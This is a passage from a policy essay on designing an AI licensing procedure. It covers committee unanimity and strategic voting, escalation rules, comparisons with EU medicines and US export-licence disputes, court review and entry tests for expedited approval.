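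Escalation after a split vote looks much like a mistrial. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, which Povilonis (2026) calls "symmetrical unanimity" in *Nonunanimous Aquittals*. The committee's rule is symmetrical too, so a doubtful member has two situations to consider. She chooses between a licence and escalation to the board if her four colleagues approve, and between a refusal and escalation if they all refuse.

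Since she has doubts, her colleagues are more likely to have them too. In the example with equal numbers of sound and flawed applications, there is a 17% chance that the other four all refuse and an 8% chance that they all approve. If her colleagues vote honestly, an honest vote is therefore her best choice too, however slow or unreliable the board is.

The protection weakens when most applications are sound, because a doubtful member's colleagues will probably vote to approve. Suppose one application in ten is flawed, the error rates are 70% and 10%, and members consider approving a flawed system nine times as bad as refusing a sound one. The doubtful member would then vote honestly only if sending the file to a board that never erred did less than about 12% as much harm as refusing a sound system. A six-month queue at the board could easily do more harm than that.

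She must also not know how the others will vote. Once she learns that all four approve, her vote decides only between granting a licence and escalating to the board. In the example with equal numbers, she would again put the chance that the application is sound at 93%. She would gain by insisting on escalation only if the board were right more than 93% of the time, by a large enough margin to justify the delay.

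The comparison with a mistrial is imperfect in other ways. *Criminal Jury Decision Rules* (2008) cites American Bar Association figures showing that prosecutors retry only about a third of cases that end in a hung jury, whereas the board has to decide every application it receives. A new jury also hears the evidence afresh, while the board starts with the same assessors' report and five sets of reasons. The board therefore has more information but is more likely to repeat a shared mistake.

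Members' votes depend most on what they expect the board to do with split votes. If they expect it to refuse every case that reaches it, a split vote amounts to a refusal, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model applies again. If they expect it to approve every case, a split vote amounts to a licence. A member with a favourable impression could then affect the outcome only when the other four wanted to refuse, which would be a reason to join them. Members have the strongest reason to vote honestly when they expect the board to judge each case on its merits.

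Coughlan's other change, discussion, lets jurors pool what they know. Jurors who want the same thing have no reason to mislead each other, so they can compare impressions and then vote for whichever decision the combined evidence supports. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) shows that a preliminary poll can pool information in this way even when some voters have fixed preferences. The voters report their private signals in the poll, see the totals and then cast binding votes. However, the proof concerns majority voting in large groups. On a committee of five under a unanimity rule, a lone doubter would see from the published count that nobody else objected.

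### How people vote in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six. Each group was assigned one of two jars, and each member privately drew a ball from it. One jar held 70% red balls and the other 70% blue, so the colour of a single ball indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it had, either by majority rule or under a rule that required unanimity for the decision corresponding to conviction. Some groups held a non-binding straw vote first.

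Under unanimity without a straw vote, participants whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. People voted more strategically in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts.

That shortfall has a large effect on group decisions. If everyone whose ball pointed to guilt voted to convict, the theoretical rates would produce wrongful convictions in 14% of innocent cases with three jurors and 19% with six. The observed rates would produce about 17% and 7%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory therefore described individual voting fairly well but wrongly predicted that wrongful convictions would be more common in the larger group.

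The participants knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, unlike committee members reading a safety case. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, removed the stated probabilities and still found strategic voting, so the effect is less likely to depend on people being given the numbers. Neither experiment shows how often experts would vote strategically after days of reading and questioning, but both give an authority enough reason not to assume that a member who votes to approve has no doubts.

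### Standing alone

A member may also give way without any such calculation. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the real participants gave it too 37% of the time, although people judging the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter never conformed. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell to roughly a quarter of its previous level.

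Later research confirms the effect but shows that its strength varies. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis covered 133 such experiments in 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In a Swiss replication, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) found that participants followed the group on 33% of trials, and still did so on 25% when they were paid for correct answers.

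Specialists reading a safety case have more at stake than students comparing lines, and more confidence in their own judgement. But the line task had an obvious right answer, whereas the assessors of Application B consider two readings of the evidence reasonable. That makes it easier for a doubtful member to conclude that four respected colleagues must be right.

Dissent is easier with an ally, so a unanimity rule puts the most pressure on a lone dissenter, whose vote is the only one blocking the licence. A member outvoted four to one has no ally, whereas two members outvoted three to two have each other.

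The prospect of escalation adds to the pressure on a lone dissenter, whom the other four may blame for months of delay, a longer hearing and possible criticism from the board. Legal scholars attribute compromise verdicts partly to an "external pressure to reach a collective decision" (quoted in Curci, 2019, *Twelve Angrier Men*). A committee might likewise agree to approve an application if the developer promises extra monitoring, without resolving the doubt about the tests.

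Unanimity gives the majority a reason to listen to dissenters. A writer for FindLaw who served on a panel deciding whether to indict suspects recalled that the majority lost interest in the dissenters once it had enough votes. When a committee needs all five votes, the majority can't ignore anyone, but it can try to wear a dissenter down instead of answering the objection. Feddersen, in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), doubted that unanimity promotes discussion as well as some people think.

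A dissenting vote can make the other votes more informative. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) argues that a near-unanimous jury may be better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one, because the dissent suggests that jurors did not simply follow each other. For the same reason, the board should not treat a four-to-one vote to approve as weaker evidence of safety than five votes from members who deferred to a respected chair.

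### Facts that only one member knows

Even without pressure to conform, discussion may fail to bring out what each member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every student received all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When many of that candidate's strengths were each known to only one student, fewer than a quarter of groups chose that candidate.

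The students could have assembled all the facts by telling each other what they knew. Instead they mostly discussed facts they all already had, which favoured another candidate. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

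In two-stage review, all five members have the assessors' report, but it does not include what individual members know from, for example, investigating bank fraud or working in a biological laboratory. The members may therefore spend most of the meeting on the report and make little use of one another's knowledge, even though they were chosen for their different backgrounds.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups were more likely to solve these problems when members arrived with different preferences, even if nobody initially preferred the right option. Disagreement made them discuss the information more thoroughly. A chair who seeks consensus early in the meeting may therefore prevent the committee from finding a fact that should change its decision.

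### Dissent as a way to delay

A unanimity rule protects honest dissenters, but it also protects a member who wants to delay a rival's launch. Such a member would only need to say that the tests were insufficient, which would be hard to disprove because the developer could always have run more. The member could also threaten to dissent unless the committee imposed a condition unrelated to safety.

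Laurent Bouton and colleagues proposed replacing unanimity with majority rule plus a veto. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) summarises their argument that this works better when members sometimes have a private preference against one of the options. Under this rule, members can vote no to express a doubt without blocking the decision, and save the veto for when they want to stop it. A licensing committee could let members vote to approve an application, refuse it, or send it to the board. The majority would decide unless somebody chose the board.

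A three-way ballot would show the authority how strongly members object, and would probably reduce needless escalations. But it would also let the committee license a system despite two mild objections, even though each objector might have noticed a different part of the same flaw. Nor would it stop a saboteur, who could vote to send every application to the board. The three-way ballot therefore suits an authority with an overloaded board better than one mainly worried about false approvals.

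Written reasons are a more direct check on bad faith. The authority could require an objector to identify the claim in dispute, the evidence against it and a test result that would settle the matter. Some honest objections will not fit that form, especially those about hazards nobody knows how to test, so the authority should not reject a dissent for lacking a proposed test. It could instead compare members' voting records over many applications. A member who objects far more often to one company's systems than to similar systems from its competitors should have to explain why.

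### Voting procedures that protect judgement

Members of many US drug advisory committees used to vote in turn. In guidance issued in 2008, the FDA recommended that they vote simultaneously and then state their votes and reasons for the record. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord later studied the sequential votes and found signs of herding, in which members follow those who voted before them.

When members vote simultaneously instead of in turn, the last member can't hear four approvals before voting. This is a better reason for the change than game theory alone gives, since *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione that voting in turn can produce the same equilibrium. However, simultaneous voting makes little difference if the discussion has already revealed everyone's position.

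Members should therefore write down a provisional vote and their reasons before they meet. The secretary could circulate the reasons without names or vote totals. Everyone would then see facts that only one member had known, as in Han and colleagues' preliminary poll, but a lone doubter would not learn that she was alone. In a group of five specialists, colleagues may guess who wrote what, and the discussion will reveal some positions. The written record would still show what each member thought beforehand.

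The provisional votes should not be binding. Some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded came from simple misreadings, and a committee that could not correct such errors would send many sound applications to the board. But members who change their votes should give a reason that the authority can check, such as "The logs show that the testers had expert help", rather than "I was persuaded by the discussion".

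Members can suffer for voting honestly if their names are published with their reasons. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models a monetary policy committee whose members are personally worse off if they vote publicly to raise interest rates, because the public wants rates left alone. A member who votes to delay a popular AI model could also face public hostility, or lose future work with its developer. The authority could give the board the names immediately but leave them out of the published reasons until the member's term ends.

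Suppose that four members are inclined to approve Application B because the model passed its main tests. The fifth, a microbiologist, knows that the step the red-teamers completed in three of their forty sessions is the one that usually stops amateurs. In an ordinary meeting, the others might spend an hour discussing the main tests and say they are satisfied before she speaks. She might then mention the three sessions briefly and vote to approve.

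If the lone dissenter has to write her reasons before the meeting, all five members read about the step that concerns her before they know how anyone intends to vote. The chair opens the meeting with her point because nobody else raised it, and the committee asks the assessors whether the testers had laboratory training. If they did, she may reasonably decide that an amateur would not have got so far, and anyone can check her reason for changing her vote. If they did not, one or two colleagues may join her. If she changes her vote without giving a new fact or argument, the chair can postpone the final ballot to the next day so that she does not have to decide in front of four people who are waiting to finish.

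## Where each vote leads: approval, refusal or escalation

A wrongful refusal by the committee is easier to correct than a wrongful approval. A refused developer has good reason to complain and can apply again with better evidence. After a wrongful approval, nobody may notice the flaw until the system does harm, and the authority can't recall model weights that the developer has published. A legislature might therefore want to treat dissent from an approval differently from dissent from a refusal.

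### Four routing rules

Two-stage review sends an application to the board after any dissent. A legislature could instead send only four-to-one and three-to-two votes for approval to the board, and make any majority for refusal final. It could let four votes decide either way and escalate only three-to-two votes. Or it could also send every refusal to the board, even a unanimous one, so that only a unanimous approval would be final.

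The table compares these rules for 1,000 applications, 100 of them flawed. As before, each member notices 70% of flaws, objects to 10% of sound applications and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Flawed systems the committee licenses | Sound systems the committee refuses | Applications that reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dissent escalates | 0.24 | 0.01 | 452 |
| Only dissent from approval escalates | 0.24 | 7.7 | 377 |
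| Four votes out of five suffice | 3.1 | 0.4 | 117 |
| Every refusal goes to the board | 0.24 | 0 | 468 |

Escalating any dissent guards against both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, but the board has to hear almost half of all applications, including the 41% of sound ones that draw an objection. Escalating only when a member dissents from an approval protects the public equally well and sends the board 75 fewer cases, but the committee refuses about eight sound systems. That may be acceptable if developers can reapply quickly.

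A supermajority rule guards against overload and a single obstructive member. The cases it keeps from the board are mainly four-to-one votes for approval, which make up 298 of the 452 cases under the any-dissent rule. Only about three of those 298 systems are flawed, so the board would hear roughly 100 such cases for each flawed system. But those three could include the most dangerous systems. The microbiologist who alone understood the red-team sessions in Application B would lose a four-to-one vote under this rule, and the developer would get its licence.

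If members share a blind spot covering 10% of flawed systems, the committee licenses 12.8 flawed systems under the supermajority rule and 10.2 under the other rules. The supermajority rule then looks better, because the extra board hearings under the other rules prevent a much smaller share of the false approvals.

Sending every refusal to the board protects developers from a mistake that all members share, such as a faulty test that makes a sound system look dangerous. In the table, it sends the board only 17 more cases than the any-dissent rule does. Most of those would be hopeless, like Application C, whose developer tested its filters on the wrong version of the model. An authority could get most of the benefit by making a unanimous refusal final unless the developer asks for a hearing.

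None of these rules catches a flaw that all five members miss. To find such flaws, the authority could send the board a random tenth of unanimous approvals, about 53 cases in this example, and have different assessors examine them.

### Medicines safety in the European Union

The closest known match to two-stage review outside AI is an EU procedure for handling safety concerns about medicines, mostly ones already on sale. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Union, 2001), a technical committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, such as suspending a drug. In an urgent review, it has 60 days to make its recommendation. It must record any differing positions and the reasons for them.

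The recommendation then goes to a coordination group of national regulators, which normally has 30 days to reach a position. If the group agrees by consensus, the member states must carry out its position. If it doesn't, the majority's position goes to the European Commission, which makes a decision that binds the whole EU. If the group departs from PRAC's recommendation, it must attach a detailed scientific explanation.

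The European Union procedure is only partly comparable to two-stage review. Each member state has one seat in the group, so the group's members represent governments, whereas members of an AI committee would vote as individuals. The Commission receives a position that a majority already supports, while the board would receive an open question. The procedure covers only medicines with national licences. If a review includes any medicine with an EU-wide licence, another expert committee gives an opinion and the Commission decides, whether or not the experts agree.

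The European Medicines Agency's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026) still describes the rule that a majority position goes to the Commission, but the EU is replacing the directive. In a May summary, *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the law firm Sidley expected formal adoption by the end of the year, followed by a two-year transition for many provisions.

Hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion for patients who have suddenly lost blood, went through this procedure more than once. In 2013 regulators restricted its use because it could cause kidney injury and death in critically ill patients and those with sepsis, but hospitals kept giving it to such patients. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl starch solutions*, PRAC recommended suspension on 12 January 2018, and the coordination group adopted its position by majority vote twelve days later. The case then went to the Commission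 because the group had not reached consensus.

In April the Commission sent it back, asking whether a suspension would leave some patients without a treatment they needed and whether further safeguards could work. PRAC considered both questions and again recommended suspension. This time a majority of the coordination group disagreed and voted to keep the product on sale, but only for accredited hospitals whose staff had training in its safe use.

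A later study found that hospitals were still not following the restrictions. PRAC recommended suspension for the third time in February 2022, and a majority of the group agreed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 24.5.2022* (European Commission, 2022) ordered the suspension but let member states defer it for up to 18 months.

The study supports PRAC's doubts about the safeguards, though it doesn't settle whether some patients would have gone without a treatment they needed. More than four years passed between the first recommendation and the suspension. An AI board that licenses a disputed system on similar conditions should state from the start which findings would end the licence, so that the authority can act on them without a new dispute.

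### How often European regulators disagree

Disputes over new medicines follow a similar path. When a company seeks national licences in several countries, one country's regulator assesses the application. The others are supposed to accept the assessment unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. If they can't resolve an objection among themselves, it goes to the coordination group, which has 60 days to reach consensus. If the group fails, the European Medicines Agency's main committee on human medicines gives an opinion, and the Commission makes a binding decision.

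Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues (2015), in *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, counted 10,392 such procedures from 2006 to 2013. Only 377 (3.6%) went to the coordination group, which settled 272 of them by consensus. The other 105, about 1% of all procedures, went to the medicines committee.

These figures are far below the 45% in the invented example, but the European system makes disagreement less likely. Generic medicines, which copy drugs that regulators already know, accounted for 78% of the procedures. When a company submitted a full set of its own data, the referral rate was 10.5%. A new AI model resembles those applications more than a generic drug does. Regulators could also object only if they saw a serious risk, whereas an AI committee member could object to any weakness in the safety case.

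Some companies withdraw weak applications before a dispute can reach the group. Ebbers and colleagues estimated from a survey that 11% of procedures failed at this earlier stage, although only 16 of the 58 companies they invited took part.

Referrals fell from 14.5% of procedures in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies learned to submit better applications and withdraw doubtful ones earlier. They also suggest that regulators got better at reaching agreement and had clearer guidance on what counts as a serious risk. A new AI board should expect its heaviest caseload in its first years. It could shorten that period by publishing the reasons for its decisions, so that developers and committee members know how it resolves common disputes.

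The medicines committee supported 68 of the 105 applications escalated to it and rejected 37, a failure rate of 35%. The rate was 12% for cases that the coordination group settled, so the dissenters had more often identified a serious problem in the cases that went furthest. Objections about the design of clinical studies led to failure in a third of referrals, while none of the 19 referrals based on specific safety concerns failed. Regulators can often deal with a known side effect by adding a warning or restricting use, but they can't repair a badly designed study. An AI board might find the same difference between a known hazard that the developer can guard against and tests that can't support the claim.

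### Export licences in the United States

American export licensing has more levels than two-stage review, and a case reaches most of them only if a dissenting department appeals. Under *Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1995), the Commerce Department receives applications to export sensitive goods. Other departments, including State, Defense and Energy, can recommend approval or refusal. If the departments disagree, the case moves up as follows.

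| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | Commerce | 9 days |
| Departmental review | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom Commerce appoints | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of department and agency heads | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
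| President | The president | 5 days to appeal |

The periods add up to exactly 90 days, the limit for either resolving an application or referring it to the president.

A disputed application moves to the Operating Committee automatically. After that, a dissenting department must appeal in writing. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal to the assistant secretaries, and the head of the department must sign any later appeal. The first two appeals must also give a legal basis. Few heads of department will write to the president about a minor shipment, so requiring their signature filters out weak objections.

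Requiring members to lodge appeals themselves would work badly for a committee of independent experts. The microbiologist in Application B has no department to support her, and she would face even more pressure to give way if she had to lodge an appeal herself. With automatic escalation, she doesn't have to decide whether to appeal.

The higher export bodies are also more political than the lower ones, but not more expert. The Review Board has to weigh foreign policy, national security, the domestic economy and the spread of weapons. Weighing these makes sense when departments disagree about whether to trust a foreign buyer, but a dispute over what a test result means should be settled by people who can interpret the test. An AI board meant to settle such disputes should include technical specialists, with help from assessors who did not work on the original report.

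### Research ethics and gambling licences

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether research on people is ethical. Its chair, or an experienced member whom the chair picks, can review certain studies alone, such as those on an official list that involve no more than minimal risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), that reviewer has all the powers of the full board except the power to disapprove the research.

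Under the University of Missouri–Kansas City's *Expedited Review*, a reviewer must refer any study they would refuse to the full board, and may refer others. Under federal guidance in HHS's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), the board must also have a way of telling its members which studies a reviewer has approved.

The arrangement protects researchers from one person's mistaken refusal but does less to prevent one person's mistaken approval, which is reasonable for low-risk studies. For the most capable AI systems, the stronger protection should be against mistaken approval. A legislature could provide it by requiring all five members to agree before granting a licence, and could still send every refusal to the board.

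Staff at Britain's Gambling Commission can grant or refuse licence applications. Before refusing one, they send the applicant a "minded to refuse" letter, and the applicant can then ask for a hearing. A company that wants an operating licence goes before a regulatory panel, which decides the case. An individual who wants a personal licence goes before an executive director. If the applicant doesn't ask for a hearing, a manager may refuse the application. Applicants have the same right to a hearing when staff intend to attach a condition to a licence.

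A similar letter would suit two-stage review. The developer in Application C would learn that its filters were missing from the version it planned to publish, and would probably withdraw. A developer that could show the assessors had tested the wrong model would ask for a hearing. The board would then hear only the refusals that developers chose to contest. But the people whom a wrongly approved system might harm get no warning letter, so a right to a hearing corrects only wrongful refusals.

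### What the board receives and whether it starts afresh

The board should receive the file, the members' votes and reasons, and a one-page statement of the dispute that both the majority and the dissenters have checked. For Application B, the statement might be that the members agree on the results of the forty red-team sessions but disagree about whether an amateur could repeat the three most worrying ones. The developer should have a chance to answer the objection, and the assessors should note any factual mistakes in the answer.

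Reviewing only the disputed point would be quick and would respect the rest of the committee's work, but the board could miss a different flaw if the dissenter objected for the wrong reason. In the invented example, 18% of the cases that reach the board under the any-dissent rule are flawed, compared with 10% of all applications. A split vote is therefore a reason to suspect the whole safety case a little more.

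At the other extreme, the board could ignore the committee and repeat the entire review. It would be less likely to copy the committee's mistakes but would need its own assessors and perhaps several more months. A workable compromise is for the board to start with the disputed point but make its own decision on the whole application. It could order new tests, and one board member could read the safety case before seeing how the committee voted.

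The board could give closer votes more scrutiny. In the example, 1% of systems with a four-to-one vote for approval are flawed, compared with 17% of those with a three-to-two vote. Three board members could hear a four-to-one case, focusing on the lone objection, and pass it to the full board unless all three thought the objection had been answered. These percentages are calculated for equally skilled committee members, so a specialist who dissents within her own field should get a full hearing.

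The board also needs a rule for sending cases back. The Commission asked reasonable questions about hydroxyethyl starch, but it returned the dispute to two bodies that had already considered it. An AI board could send each application back once, and only for evidence that somebody could obtain by a fixed date. It would then have to decide, and it would refuse the licence if the doubt remained, because the developer has the burden of proof.

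### When a deadline passes

Under the American export order, a department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection, and Commerce can proceed without it. The application must be resolved or referred to the president within 90 days, but the order doesn't grant or refuse a licence automatically if that deadline is missed.

The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council (2026). Its survey of companies also describes applications pending for one to two years. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that early in 2025 officials told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and that the pause lasted months. In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that routine applications were being held indefinitely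 despite the 90-day limit. The letter also put the Commerce Department's staff losses at roughly 20%.

Official time limits can also understate the real wait. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new medicine, but the clock stops while a company answers questions. In 2025 those stops averaged 147 days, excluding two applications with unusually long stops. The European Commission then has another 67 days to decide.

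The authority should never count a committee member's silence as approval. Otherwise, a vote could count as unanimous even if an absent member had not read the file. If a member has not voted by the deadline, the secretary should bring in a substitute or send the case to the board.

A missed deadline at the board is harder to deal with. If the developer automatically received a licence, an understaffed authority would license the systems it found hardest to judge. If the application automatically failed, officials could block a system by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason. The law could instead withhold the licence but let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. The board would have to explain the delay publicly, so the legislature could at least learn whether the cause was a difficult case or a shortage of staff.

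### What courts can review

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They can more easily decide whether the board gave the developer a fair hearing, used impartial experts and explained its decision. If the board failed to do any of these, the court should cancel the decision and send the application back to the board, so that a procedural mistake does not put an unsafe system on the market.

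The European Medicines Agency's experts gave a negative opinion on a medicine called Hopveus. The company, D & A Pharma, asked for a re-examination, which also went against it, and the Commission refused the licence in July 2020. The company challenged the refusal in court, partly on the ground that some of the experts had conflicts of interest. It lost at first, but the Court of Justice set aside that judgment in March 2024, according to Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024). By then the refusal was more than three and a half years old, and an AI model of that age would be obsolete. The authority needs to check for conflicts before the committee votes, because a court will rarely be able to give the developer a useful remedy afterwards.

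The right to sue usually favours applicants too. A company can challenge a refusal because the decision is addressed to it. But the EU's General Court did not let a patient association challenge the refusal of a medicine, as ALTIUS's *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* explains. People who feared a newly licensed AI system might also have difficulty challenging its approval. A licensing law could give a public body, such as a consumer protection agency, the right to challenge approvals on their behalf.

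American exporters have even fewer rights under Clinton's order, which creates no right to judicial review and lets only departments appeal. A licensing law for AI would probably have to give developers more rights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that US courts would probably accept a licensing scheme, even if they treated it as a prior restraint on speech, provided that Congress had authorised it by law and it had procedural safeguards. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

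The question remains open. In the 1990s, a federal district court agreed with a programmer that an export licence requirement for encryption software restrained his speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. In two-stage review, the law could make it begin when the authority issues the licence. A developer with four votes out of five would then have a right to a fair hearing before the board but no claim to a licence.

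### Overload and political override

An overloaded board may become a weak safeguard. If it receives 452 cases for every 1,000 applications and most turn out to be sound, its members will get used to approving them. They may then give the few flawed systems no more attention than the committee did.

The fall in European referrals, which supporters of the any-dissent rule can cite, does not necessarily mean that decisions have improved, because committee members who know that the board is overworked may keep their doubts to themselves. The authority should compare the number of split votes with the members' provisional votes from before each meeting. If split votes fall while the provisional votes remain as divided as before, members are probably giving way.

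An authority that still can't keep up could hire more board members, divide the board into panels or adopt the supermajority rule for less dangerous systems. It should avoid asking the committee to have fewer split votes.

Escalation creates a danger of political override because it moves a case away from specialists and towards people with other interests. The president is at the top of the American export system, and the president's administration used export controls against two AI models in June 2026. An administration can also influence cases at lower levels, since it seldom needs to overrule anyone openly if it controls the person who settles most disputes. *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the Project 2025 plan, a set of conservative policy proposals, recommended that a more senior Commerce official lead the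 resolution of disputes between departments before they go any higher.

A government can legitimately exercise some political control by setting the acceptable level of risk in advance for all developers. If ministers intervene in a single application after seeing the committee's vote, nobody can easily tell whether they are applying a principle or helping a friend.

European medicines law provides some protection against hidden interference. The European Medicines Agency's rules for PRAC bar member states from giving the committee's members instructions incompatible with their tasks. The agency must also publish PRAC's recommendations and the final decisions, so anyone could see that in 2018 the national regulators kept hydroxyethyl starch on sale against PRAC's advice.

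An AI law could adopt both protections and add a stricter rule for ministers. A minister with the power to overrule the board would have to use it in writing, publish the board's reasons alongside the new decision and allow a short period for a court challenge before the licence took effect. The delay matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

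## Expedited approval for lower-risk systems: who qualifies and what it costs

The expedited route lets lower-risk applications skip the committee and the board. Most of the systems on it will be sound, but if the licensing officer puts a dangerous one there by mistake, it gets the weakest check in the procedure.

### Three meanings of "expedited"

Expedited approval can mean that reviewers look at the same kind of evidence in less time. In 2008, for example, the FDA aimed to decide most drug applications within ten months and those for priority drugs within six, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Unless the agency hires more reviewers, each application it moves ahead delays another, and the total waiting time stays the same.

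Expedited approval can also mean a review with fewer steps. A high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, needs full approval from the FDA, normally based on a clinical trial. The rules allow up to 180 days for this, but it generally takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process*. Most other devices take a shorter route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and the FDA still examines the application but usually doesn't require a trial. A single assessor gave Application A, the small update to a licensed model, this kind of shorter review.

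Under automatic approval, a developer gets a licence if its application meets conditions the authority has published, and nobody assesses the safety case. Both of ControlAI's briefs propose this for some applications.

Doing the same review sooner costs money, and the review may be less accurate if the assessors hurry. Removing steps saves money, but assessors will then miss some flaws that a full review would have caught. If approval is automatic, the entry conditions are the only protection.

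### Who should qualify

*Beyond FLOPs* (Finn, 2026) describes the choice of which models to cover as the threshold question behind every AI policy. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California has asked officials to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that allow early, simple decisions. Those aims are also sensible for an entry test for expedited approval, but the test must distinguish harmless systems from dangerous ones as well.

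Two small updates show how hard that is. Both start from a licensed chatbot that took 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. In Application A, the developer trains the chatbot on newer text, using 2% of the original computation, and its abilities barely change. In Application D, a new example, the developer retrains the chatbot on banks' records of past break-ins, using 0.5% of the original computation, and sells it as a fraud detector. The records describe each attack step by step, and the updated model can break into company networks, which the original could not.

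Training computation is the easiest test to apply. ControlAI would require a training licence above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the authority counts only the new computation, both updates fall well below that threshold. If it counts the total, both exceed the threshold, and the harmless update goes through an unnecessary full review.

According to Mowshowitz, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act would initially class a system as low-concern, with no restrictions, if its "final training run" used less than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If that phrase covers only the update, the fraud detector is low-concern, while the harmless update uses four times as much computation and needs monthly tests. The agency could still correct these classifications, because the act defines high-concern systems by what they can do.

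Measured capability is a better guide to danger. Under the same act, the developer of a medium-concern system must test it every month. If the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must report this and stop training, and the system moves up to high-concern. Such a rule would catch the fraud detector if one of the benchmarks involved breaking into a network, but not if the list covered only weapons and biology.

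A fixed score also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The act would make sabotaging a benchmark score a misdemeanour, but Mowshowitz thinks it should be a felony. The authority could run the tests itself instead of relying on developers' honesty, but decisions would take longer.

ControlAI's American brief would automatically approve applications that are "substantially similar to existing licenses" and involve no significant capability upgrades, though developers would still need any approvals that apply to their industry. Its British brief requires only that there be no significant upgrade. Both briefs put the clause under the licence for products, like the fraud detector, that are built on an approved model.

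Neither brief defines a significant upgrade or specifies who would measure it. If the developer only has to declare that there is none, the fraud detector gets its licence automatically. That declaration may be honest, since a company that set out to detect fraud may never have tested its model for hacking abilities. If the authority tests the model first, that is a short review, and the approval is no longer automatic. Automatic approval is therefore safe only for changes that can't affect a model's abilities, such as a new company name on the licence.

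The 2024 act has a fast track for systems whose intended use is on a list that includes self-driving cars, weather forecasting, search engines, image generators and fraud detection. The developer fills in a form of less than two pages and pays no fee. The dangerous update qualifies because it is a fraud detector, but the harmless one may not, because general chatbots are not on the list.

Mowshowitz criticises the list for a similar reason, arguing that entry should depend mostly on what a system can do. He suspects that the fast track is meant mainly for small fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer adapts an existing model. The fraud detector is one such job. Robins adds that a model built for a narrow task may acquire broad abilities. For example, the best way to predict supply and demand may be to forecast events across the whole planet. ControlAI worries that a company could build a dangerous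 general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

Intended use is a better guide to risk if the developer can enforce it. If the fraud detector accepts only a bank's transaction records and can return only a risk score, a criminal would find it almost useless for planning a break-in, whatever the underlying model had learned. The safety case would have to show that customers can't get around those limits, and an assessor would have to check this.

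Similarity is the weakest of these tests, because both updates share nearly everything with the licensed model. The authority could instead have an assessor check whether the change gives a reason to doubt each claim in the original safety case. If the safety case claims that the model can't break into networks, training on newer text gives little reason to doubt it, but training on step-by-step records of break-ins gives an obvious one. The assessor could spot this from a description of the training data, before running any test.

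| Entry test | Application A (harmless) | Application D (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| New computation below 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Short route | Short route |
| Total computation below 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Full review | Full review |
| Measured capability | Short route | Full review, if the tests cover hacking |
| Intended use, on the 2024 act's list | Full review | Short route |
| Similarity to the licensed system | Short route | Short route |
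| Whether the old safety argument still holds | Short route | Full review |

The FRONTIER Act would base the level of scrutiny on the developer's size. According to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an outside examiner would certify that a large developer complies with its chosen safety framework, but only very large developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. The fraud detector could face either level, depending on which company built it.

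An authority would do best to combine the tests. It could use computation to decide which systems developers must report, then have an assessor compare the safety arguments and run a standard set of capability tests before allowing expedited approval. The assessor should be able to send the application to full review at any point but not refuse it, as with expedited review in research ethics.

### What medical devices show about approval by similarity

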